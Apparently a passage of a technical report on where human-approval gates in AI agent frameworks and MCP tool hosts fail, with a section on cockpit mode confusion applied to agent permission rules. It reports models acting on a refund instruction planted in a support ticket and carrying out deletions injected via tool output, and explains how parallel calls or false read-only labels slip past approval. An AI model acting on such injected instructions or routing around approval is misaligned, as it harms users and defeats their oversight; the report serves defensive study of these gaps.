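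All five frameworks with a gate before execution let the parallel action through. Two of them, LangGraph and LangGraph.js, share a design, so the evidence covers four independent designs. Each result was the same in at least three computing environments, so a quirk of one machine is unlikely to explain it. The clean results show that frameworks can avoid repeated and late actions without giving up parallel work.

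### How often a parallel action escapes

These tests show what the frameworks permit. For an action to escape in practice, it also has to run in parallel with a pause. In an agent driven by a language model, this usually happens when the model requests several tool calls in one turn.

Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times on each of five models. GPT-4o requested the action together with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it requested the action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rates varied greatly by task, with GPT-4o combining the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task but in none of a transfer task, where Claude combined them in 34. Llama 3.3 almost never combined the calls when accessed through one service but did so in 8% of usable runs through another, so Khan does not attribute the near-zero figures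 from the first service to caution by the model.

He then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times on the three tasks that had triggered the pattern most often. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the pause: 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek. This happened every time a model requested the combination.

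That perfect rate is largely due to the layout of Khan's workflow, which put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other, as in the refund example. Judging by his random workflows, a developer who put the pause directly before the consequential action would have seen the harmless lookup run and the action wait. The 215 runs show that live models can trigger the fault in a workflow with this layout, but not how many deployed workflows are laid out this way.

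The pattern was rare on tasks that Khan had not written. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. The models requested a consequential action in 71 of those turns, never alongside a lookup. They tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. Khan calls the gap *latent* because the models' habit keeps lookups and consequential actions apart, and the framework would do nothing to separate them if that habit changed.

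The habit has exceptions. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns on the benchmark. On five further tasks that Khan chose because they call for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Tasks of this general kind are common in τ-bench, where 60 of 165 reference solutions need at least two consequential actions. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may no longer apply.

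An attacker can also cause this pattern. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went through during the pause.

Public bug reports confirm some of these failures outside the laboratory. Khan found 13 direct reports across the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex: six about repeated work, two about cancellation and five about parallel approvals. None of the five approval reports describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding. Operators may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but the reports don't show that it has happened in a real deployment.

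### A gate outside the framework

A framework with parallel branches can make every action in a round wait for every pending approval, but this loses much of the speed gained by running them in parallel. Otherwise, just before taking effect, each action must check with a component that tracks the pause. Khan built such a component, SoundGate, as a separate program so that it doesn't depend on the framework's scheduling.

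Before each tool acts, a short wrapper around it sends SoundGate a permission request with the name of the run, a key that identifies the action (such as `refund:1182`) and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released the same key in that run. Otherwise it holds an action that needs approval and releases one that doesn't.

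In the refund example, the refund branch still starts at the same time as the approval branch, but at 60 milliseconds its wrapper sends the request to SoundGate instead of the payment service. SoundGate holds the request while other branches keep reading and calculating. When the supervisor rejects it 40 seconds later, no money has moved. If a node restarts and resubmits an action that SoundGate has already released, SoundGate refuses the duplicate. It also refuses requests from a thread that keeps running after a cancellation.

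This works partly because the developer now marks the refund itself as needing approval, whereas the original workflow attached the approval to a neighbouring node. With SoundGate, approval no longer depends on the graph's layout, but someone still has to decide which actions need a person's consent.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause. SoundGate also blocked the failures that Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. In 20 benchmark episodes where it approved everything immediately, it released all 20 legitimate actions and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. Khan proved the safety properties for a model of the gate's decision logic and found no disagreement between that model and the working program over 12 million operations. Earlier rounds of this checking had exposed two bugs, one of which could release a held action twice.

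These controls work only if every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool acts without permission and nobody receives a warning. Khan's stronger option uses Linux to block a tool's network connections to anything except SoundGate, so a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error. Controlling writes to shared files or communication with other local programs requires further operating-system limits, and Khan did not build equivalents for other operating systems.

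If the wrapper generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeat. If two different refunds share a key within one run, it refuses the second. SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released, and if it goes down, the wrappers refuse every action that depends on it. Refusing is probably the right choice for payments, but it means a SoundGate outage also stops the agent.

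### What the frameworks promised, and what has changed

A framework developer could object that nobody promised these four clauses. Khan largely accepts this, since he calls them an implied contract and leaves maintainers to say whether each behaviour is a bug or a design choice. The objection is stronger for some of his findings than for others.

Repeated work in LangGraph is the weakest evidence of a gap between documented and enforced protection. LangChain documents the restart and tells developers how to handle it, so the software behaves as described, and a developer who charges a card before the pause has missed a clear warning. The outside deadlines that Khan set for LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework are also weak evidence against those products, since neither offered a run timeout that could fail.

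LangGraph's handling of parallel actions can be defended, since the refund in the example had no gate of its own and LangGraph did hold back everything behind the gate. But LangChain writes that graph execution gets "suspended at the exact point where interrupt is called," and in its documentation from November 2026 it still doesn't mention that other nodes in the round keep running. The same page has instructions for answering several parallel interrupts, so the company clearly expects branches to run side by side. LangChain could correct the description by adding one sentence, without changing the software.

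Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows, and again saw a parallel action take effect while a workflow waited for approval. He does not count this as a mismatch, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

The reply fails for CrewAI's restored runs. CrewAI promised in writing not to repeat completed work, and version 1.15.2 repeated it.

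LangChain has repaired parts of the approval mechanism. *LangGraph v0.4* had earlier let developers answer several interrupts at once, which helps when parallel tool calls each need approval. In January 2026, maintainers closed three bugs that had sent answers to the wrong parallel interrupt or lost track of them, and merged a partial fix for single interrupts. When Khan wrote in July, the maintainer's issue about the wider barrier was still open as a possible enhancement.

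Khan also reported a defect in "sync", the setting LangGraph offers for the most reliable saving. LangChain says that in this mode the framework writes every checkpoint before it continues. Khan found that LangGraph saves a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. After a crash during these saves, one machine repeated the task's outside effects and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the repetition, and three proposed code changes would impose an order.

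In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan found that LangGraph 1.2.9 no longer had two resumption bugs from the 1.1 series, but another fault appeared in all five releases he tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. If an operator returns to a saved approval and gives a different answer, LangGraph records the new answer but acts on the old one, so changing "approve" to "reject" has no effect on the result.

The follow-up did not repeat the test with a parallel action during a pause, so it does not show whether the LangGraph 1.2.7 result holds in newer versions. A developer can check an installed version with a harmless workflow where one branch waits for approval while the other writes a line to a file. If the line appears before anyone answers the approval request, a refund in that parallel branch would also have run before approval.

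## Tool descriptions and who asks for confirmation

In Khan's tests, frameworks let actions bypass an approval step the developer had set up. When an agent's tools come from an MCP server, there may be no approval step, because either of two separately written programs could provide it, and each program's developer can leave it to the other. One is the *host*, the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or chat program. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the other program, the *server*, which carries them out.

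### What the model and the user can see

A host requests a list of tools from each server. According to *Tools* (2026), a page of the official Model Context Protocol specification, every entry has a name, a description and a schema for the tool's inputs. It may also have *annotations*, which label properties such as whether the tool only reads data. The entry doesn't include the tool's code. A model that has to clear old logs therefore chooses `purge_logs` based on what the server's developer wrote about it, and a user asked to approve the call has no more information about the code than the model has.

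MCP has no built-in way to check a tool's description against its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that submits orders to a trading exchange. According to the tool's description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution." The code contains no prompt and submits the order directly, so a model could call the tool wrongly assuming that the user would be asked to approve the order first.

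### Description-code inconsistency

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a description D, which includes its name and input schema, and code C. They compare the two on the tool's function, Φ, and on its effects on its surroundings, Ψ, such as files it changes or data it sends. A tool has a *description-code inconsistency* if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

A tool's description doesn't match its code if the claimed function differs from the actual one, or if the code has an effect that the description doesn't disclose. A description can misstate the function by claiming too much or too little. The code doesn't need to have every effect the description discloses, so a warning about heavy disk use that never happens would not count as an undeclared effect.

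The researchers divide these inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a file-search tool.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
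| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change of state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Undeclared data leak | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the search term to a remote server |

The order tool falls under two of these, because its description overclaims a confirmation step and its code changes something the user hasn't approved.

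To look for such cases at scale, the researchers built DCIChecker, a program that analyzes a server's Python source code without running its tools. For each tool, it extracts the description and collects the function behind the tool, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with this code twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once, in a separate prompt, to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, the model receives a third prompt to weigh both arguments and choose a label.

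The researchers tested the program on 400 real tools whose labels they had checked by hand, and the wording of the prompt made a large difference. With the prompt about consistency alone, the program found only 47.21% of the inconsistent tools. With the prompt about inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure reached 96.00% precision (the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent) and 97.46% recall (the share of inconsistent tools that it flagged).

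That recall figure is probably too high for the full collection. The 400 test cases were split evenly between tools the checker had flagged and tools it had passed, but overall it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. The reviewers found five inconsistent tools among the 200 it had passed. If the same rate holds for all 15,123 passed tools, the checker missed roughly 380 and its recall was closer to 83%. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the published prevalence is slightly low.

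The checker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the 19,200 it extracted from 2,214 servers. Another 2,170 had no description to compare, so the rate among tools it could check was 11.20%. 183 servers accounted for 60.30% of the flagged tools, so a user's exposure depends heavily on which servers they install.

Many of these inconsistencies have little to do with safety. In 75.2% of cases, the tool's function did not match its description. One "weather" tool, for example, looks up exchange rates and would fail at its task. The other 24.8% were undeclared side effects, which can be more serious. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. The researchers did not count how many descriptions mention a confirmation step that the tool lacks, so 9.93% is not the rate of false safety claims.

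Some of these descriptions may be out of date, because developers rarely change them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) cites a study in which Bharti tracked 19,099 servers for about three months and found that descriptions were rewritten for only 8.6% of them. That figure doesn't show how often the code changed, so some of the other servers may not have needed new descriptions.

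### Annotations as warnings

Annotations could give a host a simpler signal than a written description. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain the four that describe a tool's behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one whose changes may destroy something. `idempotentHint` means repeating a call with the same inputs is safe, and `openWorldHint` means the tool deals with outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so a host should treat a tool without annotations as one that can change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems.

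Annotations can be as wrong as descriptions. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a flag it can't trust. The specification now requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the maintainers let each host decide how much weight to give them. MCP's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for developers, is stricter and prohibits using annotations from untrusted servers to make decisions about tool use.

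A host that relies on a false read-only label may skip the only confirmation prompt that would have prevented a deletion, whereas a false destructive label only leads to an unnecessary prompt. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for a firm guarantee.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the annotations that servers send. On 27 July 2026 they took a snapshot of the official MCP registry and requested the tool list of every server with a remote address. Of these 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools, so they measured only what servers declare about them.

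Overall, 74.0% of the tools carry at least one of the four annotations, but one publisher, Pipeworx, supplies 45.0% of the tools and sets all four annotations on every one. Without Pipeworx, the share falls to 52.8%, and the most common pattern is to have no annotations.

Servers set the destructive field on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they also mark as read-only, where the field has no meaning. Only 12.9% of all tools have a value in this field that could inform a decision, and only 3.1% are marked as destructive. Excluding Pipeworx barely changes these two figures. The read-only labels on the other tools may still be useful if they are true. The researchers did not check how many tools are destructive, so the census can't be used to tell whether 3.1% is too low.

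Figures for well-known servers may look better than those for the registry as a whole. Across 2,766 tools, Afsar found that the rate of missing safety annotations was 17.3 percentage points higher in a random sample of the registry than in a curated sample.

Users may not see the annotations. When the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts. A person could therefore approve a call without learning that the server's developer had marked the tool as destructive.

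### Neither side has to ask

The specification recommends having "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations." It also recommends that applications show confirmation prompts, which suggests that the host should ask for confirmation. But it uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards means developers can depart from the recommendation with good reason, and it doesn't prescribe how to involve the user.

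The overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification is firmer, stating that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But the same page explains that "must" is binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case, so a host with no approval step can still comply with the specification. The page adds that the protocol itself can't enforce principles like this one.

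A server can also ask the user for confirmation through *elicitation*. In Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server answers a tool call by requesting more information, and the host shows the question to the user and repeats the call with the response. The user can accept, decline, or close the dialog without choosing. Servers often use elicitation to get ordinary details such as a username, but they can also use it to ask whether to delete a database.

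Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and the host declares that support with each request. Servers must handle cases where the user declines or the host fails to process the question, but the specification has no rule for whether a server that can't prompt the user should proceed with a deletion or reject it. The server also can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user.

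Developers have filled this gap with their own assumptions. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves." They also cite a Kubernetes server whose confirmation rules let actions proceed by default when elicitation is unavailable. Their November study measures how often such assumptions result in neither side asking for confirmation.

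### What servers and hosts do by default

For the server side, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 repositories from the official registry, the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program flagged candidates, and two language models then read the code of 366 of these and classified what happens before the tool acts. A third model settled disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 tools destructive.

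| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking and has no destructive annotation | 70% |
| Acts without asking but has a destructive annotation | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise acts | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

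An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval: 82 to 95%). The split between the top two rows is much less certain, because the interval for the 70% figure is 43 to 88%.

The program that flagged candidates missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories where the researchers had models list every tool. The researchers corrected the estimates for this. Two people checked 60 of the models' classifications and agreed with 58 on the type of confirmation, but they thought the models had sometimes counted reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

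When the model can supply the confirmation itself, it is usually an extra input such as `confirm=true`. The server rejects calls without this input, and its reply may include an instruction to add it. The documentation could accurately describe the tool as requiring confirmation, even though no person has to confirm anything. In trials with opencode and four SDKs (agent-building libraries), the model supplied the input and the server deleted a note without anyone seeing a prompt.

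Even servers that use elicitation often don't require the user's answer. The researchers found 168 tools that, by default, use elicitation to ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 block the action, 30 proceed without confirmation, and 100 accept confirmation from the model instead.

An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts. A second agent repeated the work for 20 of them and got the same result each time. Under default settings, 32 hosts have no approval step. Seven prompt the user before ordinary calls, Qwen Code uses a classifier, and Codex uses the tool's annotations.

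These 32 include all 16 SDKs in the study. An SDK's developers can't know what its users will build, and 12 of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a hook where one could be added, though the application developer has to switch it on. The lack of a default approval step is harder to justify in finished applications, but 16 of the 25 in the study don't have one, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat.

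In 39 of the 41 hosts, a destructive annotation doesn't change whether the host asks for confirmation. Annotations do affect prompting in Codex. OpenAI's documented promise of a prompt covers only tools that advertise a destructive annotation, but the version that the researchers examined also prompted for tools with no annotations. Codex would therefore still prompt before running `purge_logs` if the developer forgot to annotate it, but might not if the developer wrongly marked it as harmless.

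### One database tool in four hosts

The study describes a server in the registry with a tool for deleting a database. The tool asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but if the host doesn't support elicitation, it deletes the database without confirmation.

Suppose someone connects this server to Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and asks the agent to drop a test database, but the model mistakenly enters the name of the production database. Cline doesn't prompt before MCP calls by default, so it forwards the request. It also doesn't declare support for elicitation, so the server skips its confirmation request and drops the production database. Both programs work as designed, but neither gives the user a chance to refuse.

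The same mistake would turn out differently in other hosts.

| Host | Prompts before the call | Relays the server's question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | No | No | Nobody asks the user |
| Goose | No | Yes | The server asks |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | The host asks |
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | Both ask |

If the server's developer wrote in the documentation that the tool "asks before dropping a database", this would be true in Goose and false in Cline. The developer could test the confirmation thoroughly in Goose and never discover the problem.

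To estimate how common such combinations are, the researchers paired each of their 269 destructive tools with each application and weighted the tools to represent the flagged tools in the registry. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call runs with no enforced approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9%, and the server gets an answer from the user in 2.9%. Most of the remaining pairs involve Qwen Code's classifier. In separate trials with instructions planted in a tool's output, four of five inexpensive models carried out deletions the user hadn't requested.

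The 60.7% figure depends mainly on which applications the researchers chose. Servers rarely ask for confirmation, so the figure is close to the share of applications with no approval step, 16 of 25 or 64%. It fell to 47.5% when the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, and relied on their documentation. Both figures give every application the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. A person who uses one application would do better to check its default than to rely on either average.

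### What safer defaults would cost

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table gives their results for the 25 open-source applications. For tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive but the models judged not to be, the last column gives the share of pairs in which the user would be asked for confirmation.

| Default | Destructive call runs unapproved | Server refuses a destructive call because the host can't relay its question | User faces a question about a harmless flagged tool |
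|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless an annotation marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The biggest practical improvement would be for hosts to ask the user for confirmation unless a tool's annotations mark it as read-only or non-destructive. This would follow the specification's default, under which a tool without annotations counts as destructive. Having every host relay elicitation requests to the user would achieve little, because most destructive tools never send one.

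The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that appear to carry a safe label. This figure covers only tools the researchers' program flagged. With the tools it missed, the share across all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6%. Under this policy, a dishonest server developer could also avoid the prompt by marking a deletion tool as read-only. A host that prompted for everything except read-only tools would catch more mislabelled tools but interrupt the user more often.

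The number of prompts is a serious drawback. The share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question about a harmless flagged tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see many needless prompts may stop reading them. There could be even more interruptions in practice, because that figure leaves out ordinary lookup tools that the program never flagged. Many of these also lack annotations, so the host would prompt for them too. Server developers could reduce the number of prompts by labelling read-only tools correctly.

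According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, people who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Sandboxing can work for commands on the user's own computer, but a sandbox there can't protect a database that a remote server controls. An account without permission to drop databases would protect it without a prompt, if the agent doesn't need that permission for its work.

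If every destructive tool refused to run without a person's answer, no unapproved calls would go through, but 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal, making many tools unusable. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the host's prompt and the server would still refuse because it had no way to receive the approval.

Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had asked the user. This would remove the needless refusals, but the server would have to rely on the host's declaration. If a user had chosen "always allow" and the host still declared that it obtained approval, the server would drop the database even though nobody had considered that particular call.

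## Mode confusion and automation surprises

A user may forget having once chosen "always allow", and the permission mode may have changed since then. The harness can then surprise the user even when it behaves exactly as documented. Human-factors researchers call it *mode confusion* when an operator is wrong about which mode a system is in or what a mode does. Mode confusion is a common cause of *automation surprises*, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. The best-documented cases come from airline cockpits.

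### From mode errors to mode awareness

A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the device is in. Early research on these errors dealt mostly with simple devices such as word processors, which change modes only when the user does something. Sarter and Woods (1993) argue in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that this view of mode errors is too narrow for modern aircraft. An autopilot can change modes by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches an unsafe speed. A pilot can therefore make a mistake by failing to respond to a change he hasn't noticed. Sarter and Woods call the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next *mode awareness*.

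Sarter and Woods illustrate the problem with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The aircraft was in open descent mode, which leaves the engines at idle, controls speed by pitching the nose and ignores programmed altitude limits. A pilot can select this mode directly, but the autopilot also enters it if the pilot selects a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods conclude that the pilot must not have known the aircraft was that close, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

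### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route, still had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots also made 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often when the system stopped holding the selected rate of climb or descent to protect the aircraft's speed. Another 54 reports concerned rejected data entries. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use at the time, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another.

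To examine these problems more closely, the researchers also put 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular routes, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight, an observer introduced failures, and the pilot answered questions about what the automation would do.

Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how to abort it at 40 knots. If a pilot pulls the throttle levers back below 64 knots without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did mentioned it because he thought it was standard procedure, and he didn't know why it mattered. Only one pilot in the study could predict the full sequence of mode indications during takeoff.

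Later the simulator lost the radio signal that guides the final descent. The display showed this by removing two indications, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that a disappearing indicator is a poor warning. An agent's user gets the same kind of cue when a permission prompt fails to appear.

Most pilots handled routine tasks well, and experience made a major difference on only three tasks in the scenario. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The results show that people can use a system successfully for around a thousand hours without learning what it does in unusual conditions. They do not measure how often pilots make these mistakes in flight, because the study deliberately used rare situations and the pilots described the aborted takeoff without performing it.

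### Design features that invite confusion

Sarter and Woods blame both incomplete understanding and displays that make the automation's state hard to read. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and her colleagues identified six design features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists the six and applies them to a partly invented flight management system based on the MD-11 airliner's. The cases in the second, third and fourth rows below come from that paper, and the rest come from Sarter and Woods.

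| Design feature | Meaning | Cockpit case |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | Different states or inputs look alike | A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same on one display as a descent angle of 2.5 degrees |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations require different responses | An "add drag" message requires the pilot to act, but a "reduce drag" message does not |
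| Indirect mode transition | The mode changes without a command | The system interrupts a descent because the aircraft is too fast |
| Lack of feedback | The display does not reveal an important change | The mode display stays the same during that interruption |
| Operator authority limit | The system does not carry out a command | Pilots select two other modes to leave the approach mode, and neither engages |
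| Unintended side effect | A command also changes something else | Selecting a lower altitude starts an open descent |

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the behaviour a pilot would expect from the guide with the system's specification, and found different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent. This is close to an enforcement gap, because a pilot who learned the guide perfectly would still predict the wrong behaviour.

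### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

A *state machine* is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes both the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it as state machines. A program then applies the same events to both, in every possible order, and looks for a point where the two don't match.

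Rushby's example comes from a NASA study by Palmer, in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that stops a climb at the chosen altitude. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a separate levelling-off mode and disarmed capture, because levelling off had already begun.

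A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. That switched the autopilot from levelling-off mode back to vertical speed mode, which has no altitude limit unless capture is armed. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Capture had in fact armed correctly, but the autopilot had later disarmed it. The only sign was that the word "ALT" disappeared from a small window.

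Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. One is the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs and has four possible values, and the other records whether capture is armed. The pilot's model needs only one extra variable, the "ideal capture", which turns on when the pilot arms capture and off when the aircraft arrives at the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The pilot's model and the autopilot agree if

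ideal capture = (capture armed OR pitch mode = levelling off).

Both sides of this condition express whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. Rushby's program found that the condition can fail. His rules produce a failure in three steps:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot will level off | Pilot expects it to level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
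| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The rules also fail if a pilot tries to turn capture off by pressing the capture button again after the aircraft has begun to level off, because the press would arm capture instead.

These variables have only 16 possible combinations, so a person could check them by hand, but such programs routinely search tens of millions of states. A test pilot can try only a small share of the possible sequences. Rushby's approach covers all of them, but with a much simpler model of the pilot. He doesn't claim that his rules match the real autopilot exactly, and they allow some physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before getting near it. If this looser model contains no disagreement, a stricter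 version won't either. If the program does find a disagreement, an analyst has to check that it could really happen.

Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, use a similar method to judge whether a display and a user's model are adequate. They pair each state of the machine with what the user would believe. In an *error state*, the user believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. In a *blocking state*, the machine can respond to an event in a way that the user's model leaves out. A simplified model is adequate if neither state can occur. The user does not have to know every internal state, and the display can merge states if the difference doesn't matter to the task.

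Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied the method to the specification of another vehicle system and found 52 transitions that could leave the driver unclear about the system's state. They found another 23 violations caused by ambiguities that would let two manufacturers follow the same specification but build systems that behave differently.

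Some researchers object to treating a surprise as a fault in one person's mental model. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts that view with one based on *sensemaking*, in which people and their instruments work out together what is happening. A field study, *Models of automation surprise*, compared the two and found that its data fit the sensemaking account well. If the instruments made the situation hard to interpret, retraining the person will not help much. The objection applies less to Rushby's method, which derives a plausible expectation from sources such as training material and uses it to find bad designs, but the method leaves out colleagues, workload and company practice. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, use a broader method that can include organisations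 and safety culture.

### A permission rule that comes back

The same comparison works for an agent harness, which is also a program with a limited number of modes. An invented tool, based on Claude Code's documented behaviour, asks the user before running a command in Manual mode. In auto mode, an action classifier reviews the command. When the tool asks about a Python command, the user can answer "don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing all Python commands. The rule lasts across sessions, but every new session starts in auto mode, where the rule has no effect.

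| State of the tool | User switches mode | User answers "don't ask again" | User starts a new session | Agent requests a Python command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto, no rule | Manual, no rule | Not offered | Auto, no rule | Classifier reviews it |
| Manual, no rule | Auto, no rule | Manual, rule | Auto, no rule | User decides |
| Auto, rule | Manual, rule | Not offered | Auto, rule | Classifier reviews it |
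| Manual, rule | Auto, rule | Not offered | Auto, rule | Runs at once |

Suppose the user thinks "don't ask again" applies only to the current session. That is a reasonable guess, and it changes just two entries, in the new-session column:

| State in the user's model | User switches mode | User answers "don't ask again" | User starts a new session | Agent requests a Python command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
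| Auto, no rule | Manual, no rule | Not offered | Auto, no rule | Classifier reviews it |
| Manual, no rule | Auto, no rule | Manual, rule | Auto, no rule | User decides |
| Auto, rule | Manual, rule | Not offered | **Auto, no rule** | Classifier reviews it |
| Manual, rule | Auto, rule | Not offered | **Auto, no rule** | Runs at once |

Both models start in auto mode with no rule. The user switches to Manual, answers "don't ask again" and later starts a new session. The two models now disagree about whether a rule exists, but the user can't tell, because the classifier reviews Python commands either way. This could continue for months. When the user next switches to Manual and the agent requests a Python command, the user expects a prompt, but the command runs at once. No shorter sequence produces a visible disagreement.

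In Degani and Heymann's terms, the tool is in an error state from the moment the user switches back to Manual. A status bar reading "manual mode on" would not help, since it would look the same with or without the rule. The user switched to Manual for more human oversight, but the switch removed the only check on Python commands.

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. This is a sensible precaution, because those rules would otherwise let commands bypass the classifier. The settings file does not change, however, and the risk arises when the user switches to another mode and the rules immediately apply again.

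Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python or Node, which allow nearly as much. Anthropic also recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems. If someone with an old Python rule follows that advice by switching to Manual, the rule comes back into effect just before the most sensitive work. Anthropic's figures don't show how many users have forgotten their rules.

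### Mode changes in Claude Code

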